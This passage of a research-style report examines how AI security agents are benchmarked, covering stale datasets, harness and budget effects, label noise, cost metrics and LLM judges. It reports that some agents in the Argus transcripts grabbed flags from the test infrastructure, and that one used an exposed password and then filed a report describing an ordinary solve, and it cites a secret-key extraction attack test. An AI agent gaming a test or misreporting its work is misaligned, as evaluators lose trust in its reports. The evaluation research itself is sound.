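Even so, *Leveraging Siamese Networks for One-Shot Intrusion Detection Model* (2020) cites an estimate that more than 60 percent of intrusion-detection research from 2008 to 2018 used KDD Cup 99. *Intrusion Detection Systems Using Support Vector Machines on the KDDCUP'99 and NSL-KDD* (2022), a survey of one method's results on the two datasets, appeared more than 20 years after the traffic was captured. Researchers probably kept using the old data largely because they need to test a new detector on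 the same data as earlier ones to show that it is better. Each new paper gives the next researcher another reason to do the same.

### Newer tasks and harder comparisons

The Dagstuhl article proposes treating a security benchmark like a consumer price index, with a representative basket of tasks that changes as software and attacks change. Changing the tasks makes it hard to compare results over time. If one model scores 50 percent on the spring tasks and its successor scores 50 percent on the autumn tasks, the successor may be no better, or the autumn tasks may be harder. Running both models on both sets would help, but companies withdraw old models. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of one experiment for this reason.

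Live competitions provide the newest tasks. CTFusion enters several agents under one team account, keeps a separate record for each agent and forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents barely affect the contest. Between January and August 2025, there were 192 online contests to choose from. But once the write-ups are published, a later model cannot take the same test under the same conditions.

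A test can be used for longer if its tasks are private. But Angulo and colleagues point out that a private test built from published reports is contaminated from the start, because a model can read the reports. A private set of flaws from public audits would have this problem. Private tasks also make errors harder to find. OpenZeppelin could check EVMbench's labels only because OpenAI and Paradigm had published them.

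Evaluators can avoid published flaws by generating tasks, for example by having a program insert new flaws into existing code. This produces many tasks with known answers, though the original code may contain other flaws that the answer key omits. Artificial tasks can also contain clues, and *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that models can infer the type of flaw in some synthetic benchmarks without analysing the code. If a language model writes the tasks, it may favour the kinds of flaw that similar models find easily, which would raise their scores.

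The Dagstuhl article suggests a compromise in which evaluators keep one stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and add a changing set of recent ones. The stable set will still age, so a rising score on it means little unless scores on the recent tasks rise too. Evaluators could also publish each private set when they retire it, so outsiders could check the labels and correct the old scores.

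## Tests on 54 web targets: how setup, budget and chance change a score

Even when a benchmark's tasks and answers are correct, the same model can get very different scores on it, because the score also depends on the harness, tools, time limit, spending limit and number of attempts. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that evaluators should test the complete agent, since the harness shapes what the model can do and remember.

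In *Introducing Apex* (2026), the security company Pensar ran one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in three harnesses on Argus, its own benchmark of 60 web applications with planted flaws that lead to a flag. The agent gets only a web address, and each challenge had a 30-minute limit. The model passed 35 percent of the challenges in Pensar's own harness, 30 percent in PentestGPT and 27 percent in Raptor.

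ProjectDiscovery, which sells a competing agent called Neo, later ran the same model on the same applications. The model passed 33 of 60, or 55 percent. The company set no time limit and allowed $20 per challenge. It had also repaired some applications that were downloading newer software without the flaw, so the harness does not explain the whole gap.

ProjectDiscovery advertises a score of 85 percent for Neo. To get it, the company gave the challenges that Haiku failed to three stronger models in turn:

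(33 + 12 + 3 + 3) / 60 = 51 / 60 = 85%

This is a fair score for the product, since a customer would get all four models, but no single model earned it.

The information an agent starts with can matter even more. *SoK*, a survey of security agents (Khurana and Jain, 2025), cites an experiment in which giving an agent a description of the flaw raised its success rate from 7 to 87 percent.

### What the transcripts showed

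*Watching Agents Work*, an August 2026 report by ProjectDiscovery researcher Tarun Koyalwar, describes what he found when he read the transcripts of Argus attempts. He discarded six broken applications and kept 54. He tested Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and four open-weight models, which anyone can download: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Together, the open models passed 52 targets and Anthropic's passed 48. Kimi K3 passed 45 of the 52, and the other three open models added seven. Koyalwar does not conclude that the open models are better, because changes to his harness moved the result by more than this four-target gap. Group totals also depend on group size, since each extra model is another chance to pass a target.

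A "loaded" harness solved eight fewer challenges than an empty one, according to *Benchmark Scores Are a False Flag*, ProjectDiscovery's announcement of a webinar on the study. That is a difference of 15 percentage points if both ran on all 54 targets. Neither the announcement nor Koyalwar's write-up describes what the loaded harness contained, so the cause is unclear.

A smaller test shows one way that extra parts can lower a score. pwnkit's *2026-04-11 Triage Ablation Results* (2026) compared a bare version of a security agent with one that filtered its findings. The bare version got 43 of 50 flags and the filtered version got 41, a difference that could easily be chance. The filtered version reported 25 findings instead of 67 and cost $0.53 per flag instead of $0.33. If most of the removed findings were wrong, an engineer who has to read them would probably prefer the filtered version,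 but a count of flags doesn't measure that benefit.

Koyalwar calls his figures solve rates, but they are pass rates, because they count any flag obtained. He read 54 failed attempts (the match with the number of targets is a coincidence). In only one did the agent fail because it did not find the flaw, while in 46 it attacked the right flaw but could not finish. One agent worked out the whole attack but left a special character unencoded in its request. Another read the correct server name in a file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server. Pensar also found that failures at the last step were the most common kind in its own tests.

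These results probably understate how hard it is to find flaws in practice. An agent on Argus is searching an application known to contain a flaw, whereas a real website may have none. When agents in Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* had to choose targets within a wide domain, their performance fell and the cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

The score also didn't show that half of the successes departed from the intended path. Some of these agents found a different working exploit, which takes real skill and would matter to a client. Others took the flag from the test's own infrastructure. In one attempt, the agent's attack on the database was already working when it found an exposed password and used that instead. Its final report described an ordinary solve and didn't mention the password.

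Six challenges revealed the flag without any exploit, one of them in response to an ordinary purchase. The write-up does not make clear whether these are the six that Koyalwar discarded. If they were still among the 54, they could account for up to 11 percentage points of a model's score (6 / 54).

Koyalwar concludes that his scores are a lower bound, because a model that failed might have succeeded with another attempt or a larger budget. This is true of the ability to get a flag, but the scores could overstate the skill the tests were meant to measure, since some flags required no exploit.

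ProjectDiscovery has an interest in persuading buyers that they need more than a benchmark score, and it used the study to promote a webinar. But the findings also weaken its own advertisement, because the 85 percent it advertises for Neo is a count of flags on Argus. A more practical problem is that Koyalwar classified the attempts by hand. His write-up mentions no second reviewer and leaves the underlying data to his talk. *BSides 2026* (Underhill, 2026), a trade-press report of that talk, repeats the results without checking them.

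### How far chance can move a score

If an agent passes half of 23 independent tasks, the rough 95 percent interval around its score is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 23) = 0.20, or plus or minus 20 percentage points

An equally good agent could score well above or below 50 percent on another 23 tasks of the same kind. Kimi K3's score of 45 out of 54, or 83 percent, has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many tasks.

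Testing two harnesses on the same tasks allows a more precise comparison, because a hard task is hard for both. The comparison depends on how many tasks changed from pass to fail and how many from fail to pass. If the fuller harness lost eight tasks and gained none, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1 percent of the time. If it lost 16 and gained eight, chance would do so about 15 percent of the time. ProjectDiscovery has not published this breakdown. It also promised in its announcement to cover how repeat runs affect a score, but neither the announcement nor Koyalwar's write-up gives any numbers.

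### One success for the attacker, no mistakes for the defender

Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in five is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 83%

Now suppose a defensive agent judges 95 percent of cases correctly. Its chance of getting 20 independent cases in a row right is:

0.95²⁰ = 36%

The first calculation applies to an attacker who can keep trying, because one success is enough. If the target would notice the first failure and lock the attacker out, the 30 percent figure applies instead. The second calculation applies to a defender who relies on the agent to close cases without review, since any of the 20 could be the real intrusion.

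Both calculations change if the attempts depend on one another. A 30 percent average might mean that the agent always breaks into 30 percent of systems and never into the rest, in which case further attempts add nothing. In a less extreme case, the agent has a 60 percent chance on half of the systems and no chance on the others. Five attempts then succeed on about 49 percent of systems:

0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) = 49%

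| | Independent | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker succeeds at least once in five attempts | 83% | 30% |
| Defender gets 20 cases in a row right | 36% | 95% |

The defender's 95 percent is less reassuring than it looks because, with full dependence, the agent gets all 20 cases wrong the other 5 percent of the time. This could happen if the agent always misses one type of attack, which an attacker who discovers it can use repeatedly.

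Attempts can also affect each other through the test environment. ProjectDiscovery found that about nine of the 60 Argus applications stayed altered after one attempt, for example because the agent had changed the administrator's password. That could lock out the next agent or make its work easier. Neo also carries memories from one task to the next, but the company switched this off for the test. An attacker would presumably leave it on, so later attempts could do better than predicted by the calculation that treats attempts as independent.

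An evaluator can account for dependence by resetting the environment and reporting how often the agent passed each task, instead of only the average.

### When cost is part of the score

Running more or longer attempts costs more money. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured what models achieve in attack and defence for a given amount of money. It used 39 Cybench challenges for attack and Boss of the SOC (BOTS) for defence. BOTS is a public competition in which participants search a company's logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Every model used the same basic harness and had three attempts at each task, with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt.

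| Model | Cybench success | Cybench refusals | Cost per Cybench success | BOTS points | Cost per 1,000 BOTS points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $0.39 | 81.0% | $6.76 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | $0.48 | 73.0% | $5.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | $0.44 | 83.7% | $3.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | $1.06 | 93.9% | $2.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | $0.48 | 92.1% | $3.55 |
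| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | $0.14 | 91.4% | $4.70 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 117 | none | 88.4% | $3.52 |

The Cybench costs in the table are a third of those Kassianik and colleagues published, because they seem to have divided the cost of all three attempts by the number of challenges solved in an average attempt. They report a total cost of $94.58 for Opus 4.8. Over 39 attempts, that would average $2.43 each, above the $2.10 limit, but over 117 attempts it averages $0.81. The costs per 1,000 BOTS points are as published and probably have the same problem. This does not affect the ranking.

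The models rank differently when cost is included. DeepSeek v4 Flash ranks second on Cybench by success, but Luna costs less per success. The ranking changes much more between attack and defence. GPT-5.5 leads on Cybench, which tests attack, while Opus 4.8 scores highest on BOTS, which tests defence, at less than half of GPT-5.5's cost per point.

Cost per success is misleading by itself. Sol looks cheapest per success on Cybench only because it refused 106 of 117 attempts, and refusals cost almost nothing. An average also hides how much more the last few successes cost. Kassianik and colleagues counted 89 successes that DeepSeek v4 Flash reached before spending $0.80 on an attempt, at $0.34 each. The rest of the budget produced 12 more at about $1.54 each.

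On BOTS, doubling the same model's spending limit to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent, and the 95 percent interval for the change ran from −4.9 to +6.9 points. Kassianik and colleagues infer that defensive work depends more on choosing the right searches than on spending. That fits Opus 4.8, which made fewer than half as many tool calls as GPT-5.5, but they tested only one defensive dataset.

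Another problem with the BOTS results is that the questions have been public since 2017, so some models may have scored well partly by recalling the answers. When the models received only the questions, without logs or tools, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9 percent of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0 percent, while Fable 5 earned 14.6 percent.

A change in the agent's setup can also affect a score more than the choice of model. Conference Intel's *Breaking BOTS* (2026) summarizes a talk on how a developer raised an agent's BOTS score from 56 to 100 percent. The agent finally reached 100 percent when the developer had it investigate the whole incident before it saw any questions. The 44-point gain is about twice the gap between the best and worst models in the table. However, the developer refined the agent on the same competition, so it would probably do worse on a new incident.

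A score can even depend on the user's account. After OpenAI verified the account that Kassianik and colleagues were using, Sol's Cybench score rose from 9.4 to 87.2 percent, while its BOTS score fell from 91.4 to 78.8 percent. Verification probably explains much of the Cybench increase, since Sol had often refused before, but other conditions may also have changed between the runs.

The costs also leave out the time people spend checking an agent's work. If a security analyst earning $60 an hour spent ten minutes on each answer, each review would cost $10, far more than the agent's spending limit. A company might then save money by using a more expensive model that needed less checking.

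### Model versions and compression

A score can change even when the model's name and the rest of the setup stay the same. Evertz and colleagues checked 72 papers for nine pitfalls. Four of the pitfalls concern this sort of detail: cutting off long inputs, using one fixed prompt for every model, applying results from one model to others, and failing to identify the version tested. The other five concern data: unverified training data from the internet, unchecked labels written by a model, leaked test answers, training on other models' output, and reliance on unrelated features.

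Evertz and colleagues tested how much the model version matters by repeating an experiment on detecting hateful posts, whose paper had named the model only as GPT-4. One version of GPT-4 caught 82 percent of the hateful posts and another caught 41 percent. The second raised fewer false alarms, so it was stricter about what counts as hate, not simply worse.

Open-weight models vary for another reason. To run them on cheaper hardware, people compress them by storing each number in fewer bits, a process called quantization. Evertz and colleagues gave compressed models the secret-key test, in which an attack succeeds if the model reveals the key:

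| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7b, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7b, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7b, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |

Two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama from different sources had attack success rates of 15.5 and 58.2 percent, so a model's name and compression level are not enough to identify what someone tested. Evertz and colleagues observe that heavily compressed models appear more vulnerable, but the 2-bit Llama 2 from Ollama had the lowest rate in the table. That model may have been too damaged to repeat the key, in which case its low rate is not a sign of security.

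A model cannot find a flaw if its input is cut off before the faulty line. About half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets are longer than 512 tokens (words or word fragments), yet eight of the 15 papers on finding flaws used at least one model that could read no more than that.

### CLASP: scoring how an agent succeeded

Mudita Khurana of Airbnb and Raunak Jain of Intuit want evaluators to record how an agent reached its result. Their framework, CLASP (Closed-Loop Autonomous Security Performance), has two sets of scales from 1 to 5. One rates the security work: reconnaissance, exploitation, finding the cause, patching and checking the fix. The other rates the agent's planning, tool use, memory, reasoning, perception and reflection. An agent that follows a fixed script gets a 1 for planning, and one that improves its plans from experience gets a 5.

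Such a profile could help a developer more than a pass rate does, because it shows why an agent failed. The agent that left a character unencoded had a problem with tool use, while the one that sent 24 requests to the wrong server had a problem with reflection, the ability to notice its own mistakes.

Khurana and Jain also propose a single score for agents that both find and fix flaws:

CLC = efficacy × efficiency

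Efficacy depends on how many flaws the agent repairs, whether the repairs are correct and how long they take. Efficiency measures how closely the level of each ability the agent used matches the level the task required, and using either too much or too little lowers the score.

This formula can favour the worse agent. Suppose a task requires planning at level 3 and no other ability counts. With the penalty that Khurana and Jain suggest for planning, an agent at level 4 gets an efficiency of 0.50, while one at level 2 gets 2/3, or 0.67. If the first agent's efficacy is 0.80 and the second's is 0.65:

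- Level 4: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40
- Level 2: 0.65 × 0.67 = 0.43

The less effective agent ranks higher. Khurana and Jain want to discourage waste, but an evaluator could measure it directly in dollars, as Kassianik and colleagues do.

Nobody appears to have validated CLASP yet. Khurana and Jain applied its scales to 21 published works but did not calculate a CLC score for any of them. The raters largely agreed, with a kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), though Khurana and Jain call their reliability figures provisional. This agreement shows that people can apply the scales consistently, but the ratings may still fail to predict how an agent will perform.

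The paper's main evidence is that the five best-performing agents all scored above 3 for planning and reasoning. But the 21 works used different models and tasks, so a stronger underlying model could explain both the better planning and the better results. An AI-written review of Khurana's March 2026 talk, included in Conference Intel's *Rethinking how we evaluate security agents for real-world use* (2026), also calls for empirical validation. A suitable experiment would improve only the planning of one agent, keep its model and budget fixed, and check whether the change in its CLASP profile predicts its results on new tasks.

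## Alert triage and code review: tests without a reliable answer key

The Boss of the SOC questions have definite answers because the organizers staged the attack. In ordinary defensive work, where nobody has staged anything, an analyst doing alert triage decides whether a warning from a monitoring tool indicates an attack. A code reviewer decides whether a suspicious passage is a real flaw. Often neither learns whether the decision was right.

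Suppose an alert shows that an employee logged in from Brazil at 3 a.m. If the analyst phones her and she is on holiday there, the alert is probably a false alarm. If the analyst just assumes she is travelling and closes the alert, the company's records will also show a false alarm, even if someone stole her password. People also close warnings in bulk. *[un]prompted Conference* (2026), a list of talks from a practitioners' conference, describes a talk by two Netflix engineers with the phrase "Mass-closed 200 AI-generated findings". A company that used such records as an answer key would treat all 200 findings as harmless, whether or not anyone had read them.

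The right answer can also depend on the organization. A remote-control program may be the IT department's usual tool at one company and a sign of a break-in at another. The design software company Figma has its code-review agents use a shared policy of 68 precedents, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec, and a verdict that is correct under that policy could be wrong elsewhere.

Attacks are easier to score because a working exploit shows that the attack succeeded. Kassianik and colleagues observe that evaluations of security agents commonly concentrate on attacks, which could make agents look more capable than they are. METR's *Research Update* (2025) warns that if models are much better at tasks a program can check, tests made of such tasks will overstate how useful the models are for other work.

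### How a few wrong labels spoil a score

In a March 2026 talk on this problem, Joshua Saxe argued that the usual metrics, such as precision and recall, fail in security because the labels are unreliable. Saxe was then a technical lead for AI security at Meta and had earlier led the research group behind malware detectors at the security company Sophos. According to an AI-written review of the talk, 1 to 3 percent of labels are wrong, which limits what one can measure.

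An error rate of 1 percent sounds harmless, but it can do a lot of damage when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, and that 1 percent of the labels in each class are wrong:

| | Labelled as attack | Labelled as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless alerts | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 198 | 9,802 | 10,000 |

A perfect detector flags the 100 real attacks and nothing else. Measured against the labels, it gets:

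- Recall: 99 / 198 = 50%
- Precision: 99 / 100 = 99%

The detector appears to miss half of the attacks, although it missed none. If 3 percent of the labels were wrong, its measured recall would be 25 percent (97 / 394). If half of the 10,000 alerts were attacks, a 1 percent label error rate would lower its measured recall only to 99 percent.

Wrong labels also hide progress. A detector that finds 90 of the 100 attacks, with no false alarms, would have an apparent recall of about 45 percent. If its developers then fixed every remaining mistake, the score would rise by only five points.

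The better detector still scores higher in this example because the errors are random. TensorZero's *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents* argues more generally that a noisy grader can tell a stronger agent from a weaker one if the test is large enough. TensorZero makes software for building AI applications, but its argument relies on standard statistics.

The argument fails when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the 99 harmless alerts with the wrong label all came from an old rule that labeled any login from abroad as an attack. A detector that found the 99 correctly labeled attacks and copied the rule would have a recall of 100 percent, 50 points higher than the perfect detector. A larger test with labels from the same rule would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

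Evaluators can sometimes raise the ceiling. In this example, they could recheck the 198 alerts labelled as attacks, which are only 2 percent of the total. Correcting the 99 wrong labels would raise the perfect detector's recall to 100 percent (99 / 99), though one real attack would still be labelled harmless. Saxe's objection is more serious when rechecking cannot establish the correct label, for example because the company has deleted the logs.

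### The Deception Benchmark

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has tried to build a code-review test with reliable labels. AWS's *The state of AI for security* (2026) introduces the Deception Benchmark, a set of 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages. About half are vulnerable. The rest look dangerous but are safe, for example because the code passes a visitor's input to a database in a way that prevents the input from running as a command. The model has to classify each sample in a single pass, without tools.

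AWS scores 9,695 of the samples and mixes in the others as decoys. In 6,988 of the scored samples, the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a subtle fix in the code. In the other 2,707, both versions have the same code but different surroundings. For example, one version might let an attacker make the server send requests to internal systems, while a network rule blocks those requests in the other.

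AWS tested 12 models with two prompts. The direct prompt asked for a verdict. AWS calls the other "proof-of-exploit", so it presumably required the model to show how an attack would work. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | False alarms, direct | Missed flaws, direct | False alarms, proof-of-exploit | Missed flaws, proof-of-exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
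| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

With the direct prompt, the 12 models falsely flagged between 41.5 and 99.0 percent of the safe samples as vulnerable, and none missed more than 5.2 percent of the flaws. A model that calls everything vulnerable misses nothing, so the low miss rates are not evidence of skill. Mistral Large nearly did this, and its accuracy was 52.2 percent. The proof-of-exploit prompt reduced false alarms for every model, but the models then missed between 7.0 and 44.2 percent of the flaws. AWS considers a model practical to use only if both error rates are below 10 percent, and no model achieved that with either prompt.

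These rates do not predict how often the models would be wrong about ordinary code, because AWS selected the samples for difficulty. While building the benchmark, it tested each sample on leading models and discarded or hardened any that a model got right easily. This selection probably affected the false-alarm rate most, since the models still recognized nearly all of the vulnerable samples. It may also have been unfair to the models used for this step, which AWS's announcement does not name.

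The labels look accurate. Several reviewers checked each one without seeing one another's verdicts, and AWS moved a sample to the unscored group if the reviewers could not agree. People then reviewed 100 random samples from the scored group and found no errors. By the 3 / *n* rule, the true error rate is probably below about 3 percent, or roughly 290 wrong labels. On a balanced test, so few errors could not explain false-alarm rates of 40 percent or more.

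This process can still introduce a wrong label, despite AWS's claim that it never can, because all the reviewers could make the same mistake. Setting disputed samples aside also makes the test easier than the job, because a working reviewer cannot skip the cases on which colleagues disagree.

AWS tested only what a model can do in a single pass. It argues that a model given another try would just repeat the same judgement, but an agent with tools can also collect new evidence. It could run the code, attempt the attack on a copy of the system, or look up the network rule. A failed attack would not prove that the code is safe, but it would be stronger evidence of safety than a second reading.

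AWS has a commercial interest in the subject, and one of its models, Amazon Nova 2 Lite, was in the test. That model did not do especially well, with 70.1 percent accuracy on the proof-of-exploit prompt against 79.3 percent for Claude Opus 5. A more practical concern is that outsiders cannot find wrong labels the way OpenZeppelin did on EVMbench, because AWS keeps the labels secret so that nobody can train on them.

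The tendency to raise an alarm matters more when an agent can act on it, because the agent can cause an outage by disconnecting a healthy server. *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) describes a test of eight models that investigated incidents and had tools to contain an attack. When the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also acted in 45 to 97.5 percent of the episodes that they should have left alone.

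### When 90 percent precision falls to 8 percent

Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of real flaws and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of safe code, which is right at the limit of what AWS would accept. On a balanced test of 10,000 samples, it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so its precision is 90 percent. Now suppose that only one sample in a hundred is vulnerable:

- Correct alarms: 90% of 100 = 90
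- False alarms: 10% of 9,900 = 990
- Precision: 90 / (90 + 990) = 8.3%

The detector is as good as before, but 11 of its 12 alarms are now false. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking all 1,080 takes 180 hours, including 165 hours on false alarms. To keep its precision at 90 percent, the detector could raise only ten false alarms on 9,900 safe samples, a rate of 0.1 percent.

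The share of real cases, known as the base rate, is often far below one in a hundred. A talk listed in *[un]prompted Conference* describes how Salesforce, a business software company, watches for abuse of the AI agents its customers build. These agents receive about 1.8 million prompts a day, which Salesforce's monitoring system reduces to fewer than 30 alerts. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of the prompts would produce 180 false alarms a day.

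The base rate also depends on what happens before the detector runs. If an older scanner has already removed most of the safe code, one sample in ten might be vulnerable, and the same detector would have a precision of 50 percent. Its false-alarm rate would probably change too, because the remaining code looks suspicious. A buyer therefore needs both error rates, measured on cases like their own, and an estimate of how many of those cases are real, none of which can be learned from a precision figure on a balanced test.

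### Simulated investigations and their fixed answers

An evaluator who invents the incident can be sure of the answers, but someone has to decide in advance what the right question is and what counts as a correct answer. SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* examines what four benchmarks leave out as a result. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that monitors a company's systems for attacks.

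Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench is the most realistic of the four. An agent searches 57 tables of logs from a fictional company, covering 44 days and eight attacks, and earns partial credit for correct steps. In the original experiments, the best model scored 0.368 out of 1. Meta's CyberSOCEval uses multiple-choice questions about malware logs and threat reports, and models got roughly half of the questions about reports right. CTIBench, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, also tests knowledge of threats through separate questions. Meta's CyberSecEval 3 covers risks such as phishing and insecure code, so it was not designed to test defensive operations.

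SentinelLABS objects that these benchmarks test isolated tasks, whereas analysts have to decide which alerts to open, which logs to request and when to ask for help. The writer of a multiple-choice question has already made most of those decisions. None of the four benchmarks measures how long it takes to detect or contain an attack. They also give an agent no credit for answering that more checks are needed first, which is often the right response to an unclear alert.

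This is a fair account of what is missing, but SentinelLABS goes too far in concluding that none of the benchmarks measure what matters to defenders. An agent that cannot find the answer in a tidy set of logs is unlikely to find it in a messy one, so a low score on ExCyTIn-Bench is useful even if a high one would not be. SentinelLABS also claims in its summary that all of the benchmarks use language models to evaluate other language models, but according to the review itself, CyberSOCEval and CTIBench used models to write questions, and CyberSOCEval scores the answers with an ordinary algorithm. SentinelLABS belongs to SentinelOne, which competes with Microsoft in selling security software.

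Elastic, another company that sells security software, built a test that includes more of the workflow. It plants signs of an intrusion in a working copy of its product and gives each model the same agent, data and tools. The agent can look up a suspicious file, find out who is on call, open a case and create a chat channel. The 21 prompts, three for each of seven skills, range from clear requests to vague ones, such as asking whether some "noise" on a server is a real threat. Elastic ran more than two dozen models, removed their names from the records and had a judge score each answer from 1 to 10.

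The judge sees what the agent did as well as what it wrote. If an agent labels a file malicious without looking it up, it can get at most 6 points, even if the verdict is right. Elastic also tests any automated workflow that an agent writes by running it. Both checks catch failures that a grader reading only the final answer would miss.

However, the intrusion is real in all 21 prompts, so an agent that always answered "attack" would give the right verdict every time. One prompt tells the agent not to escalate if the threat is benign, but the correct response is still to escalate. Elastic's separate test of grouping alerts uses about 95 alerts from eight intrusions, each on a different computer, so it apparently includes no attack-free computer either. Neither test can measure how often a model raises false alarms, the error that spoiled the models' results on the Deception Benchmark.

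Elastic's choice of malicious file creates another problem. To avoid handling real malware, Elastic used the digital fingerprint of the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can test them. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, therefore gives the same verdict every time. But an experienced analyst who recognized the fingerprint would suspect a drill or a test, and under Elastic's rules an agent that called the file clean would be marked wrong. Elastic's fixed answer is therefore not the one the evidence best supports.

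### Grading the reasoning

If nobody can be sure the verdict is right, a grader can look at how the agent reached it. Saxe recommends judging an agent as one would a human security engineer, by the quality of its reasoning as well as its conclusions. According to the conference list, he would also score how it gathers evidence and uses tools. CLASP's scales have a similar purpose. Experts would take too long to read every transcript, so the practical question is whether a language model can apply written criteria as they would.

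In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could judge an agent's attacks on a practice network of five Windows computers. They broke the qualities of a good attack into yes-or-no criteria. For example, "the agent respects the scope" could become a requirement that it leave one particular machine alone. The judge model searched the agent's transcripts, which averaged 138 tool calls, and decided whether the agent had met each criterion. Human experts judged the same criteria, and the researchers treated the experts' decisions as correct.

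They tried 13 judge models. The three with the highest accuracy were:

| Judge | Accuracy | F1, all criteria | F1, objectives | F1, operational security | F1, tradecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2 | 81% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

A judge that guessed at random had an overall F1 of 0.49. The best judge did much better, but at 85 percent accuracy it would still get about three criteria in 20 wrong. It did well on whether the agent had achieved its objectives, which a program can often check anyway. Evaluators most need a judge for criteria like operational security, which includes working without being noticed, and there the best judge's F1 was only 0.50.

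GPT-4.1 was much better at that category, but it had also produced the transcripts, so it was grading its own output. The category breakdown may also be unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has an overall F1 of 0.72 but no more than 0.56 in any category, and an ordinary F1 for the whole set must lie between the lowest and highest category scores.

Some of the judges' mistakes have simple causes. One criterion put a particular account off limits. Weaker judges passed the agent after reading a handful of its commands and not seeing the account, with more than 100 still unread. Other judges mistook cracking a stolen password file for brute-force password guessing, which was forbidden. Caldwell and colleagues found that more precise wording fixed such misunderstandings.

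This is still weak evidence for using such judges in alert triage. It comes from three transcripts of one agent doing one task, which was an attack rather than triage. The experts never disagreed with one another, but they had helped write the criteria, so other experts might not agree as readily. The judge models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Caldwell and colleagues work at Dreadnode, which has the same commercial interest here as in its Cybench audit.

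#### A good explanation of a wrong decision

A bad decision can also score highly on written criteria. In the earlier example of the employee's login from Brazil, an agent might mistakenly open the calendar of a colleague with the same surname, find a trip to São Paulo, cite it and close the alert. The agent would meet the criteria for checking travel plans, citing evidence and explaining its conclusion, even if the login was an attack. A grader would have to reopen the calendar to notice the mistake.

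In *llm bug bounty pipeline 2026*, a bug hunter reports this failure in a system where one model looked for flaws and another checked its findings. The checker "routinely confirmed" findings that were plausible but wrong. The account also mentions someone else's earlier system, which submitted 12 reports that were all false alarms. These are anecdotes, but they show why agreement between two models is weak evidence when both rely on the same explanation.

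Elastic's limit of 6 points for unsupported answers would not help in the calendar example, because the agent looked up the evidence but misread it. A more direct safeguard is to test the judge on cases whose outcome is known and report how often it approves a wrong decision. Evaluators can also improve the criteria by checking the judge's work. For its cheating reviews, CAISI started with reviewer models that flagged too much, had people read the flagged cases, and refined the criteria. Flagging too much at first makes sense because people can discard a false accusation, but they are unlikely to see a case that no model flagged.

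### Measuring agents at work

Saxe goes further in *Lessons Learned in Building Agents for Cyber Defense*, a talk for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. He calls on developers to move from laboratory tests to measurement in production, or everyday use, and to improve agents according to how they behave "in the world". A fixed set of labelled files could show whether a change improved a malware detector, but he says this method does not transfer to an agent that spends an hour investigating a weakness across a large company's systems.

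Tests in real use have the right base rate and context, which laboratory tests tend to get wrong. GitHub's secret scanner looks for passwords and keys left in code. According to another issue of tl;dr sec, a new verification step cut customer-confirmed false positives by 75 percent. This is a better sign of usefulness than a score on invented code, because the customers knew whether the keys were real.

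But customers can only confirm false alarms they have seen. Nobody reports a leaked key that the scanner overlooked, and a scanner could eliminate false alarms by reporting nothing. To measure what an agent misses, a company has to plant some cases itself. SentinelLABS suggests that exercises in which one team attacks and another defends are more realistic than a fixed set of questions. These exercises also provide attacks that are known to be real.

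Saxe is now co-founder and chief technology officer of Abundant Security, a startup that builds autonomous agents for cyber defence. Measuring performance in production suits a company that already has agents running for customers. It helps a buyer less, since the buyer has to choose between products before installing either and would have to trust each vendor's account of its own results.

It also finds faults late. Anthropic warns that without tests before release, developers have to wait for complaints and cannot tell a real decline from noise. In security, they may learn of a fault from a break-in. Stripe, the payments company, used both methods for its security agents, according to the conference list. It first compared the agents' answers with a trusted set and had a language model judge them, then released the agents to its developers in phases.

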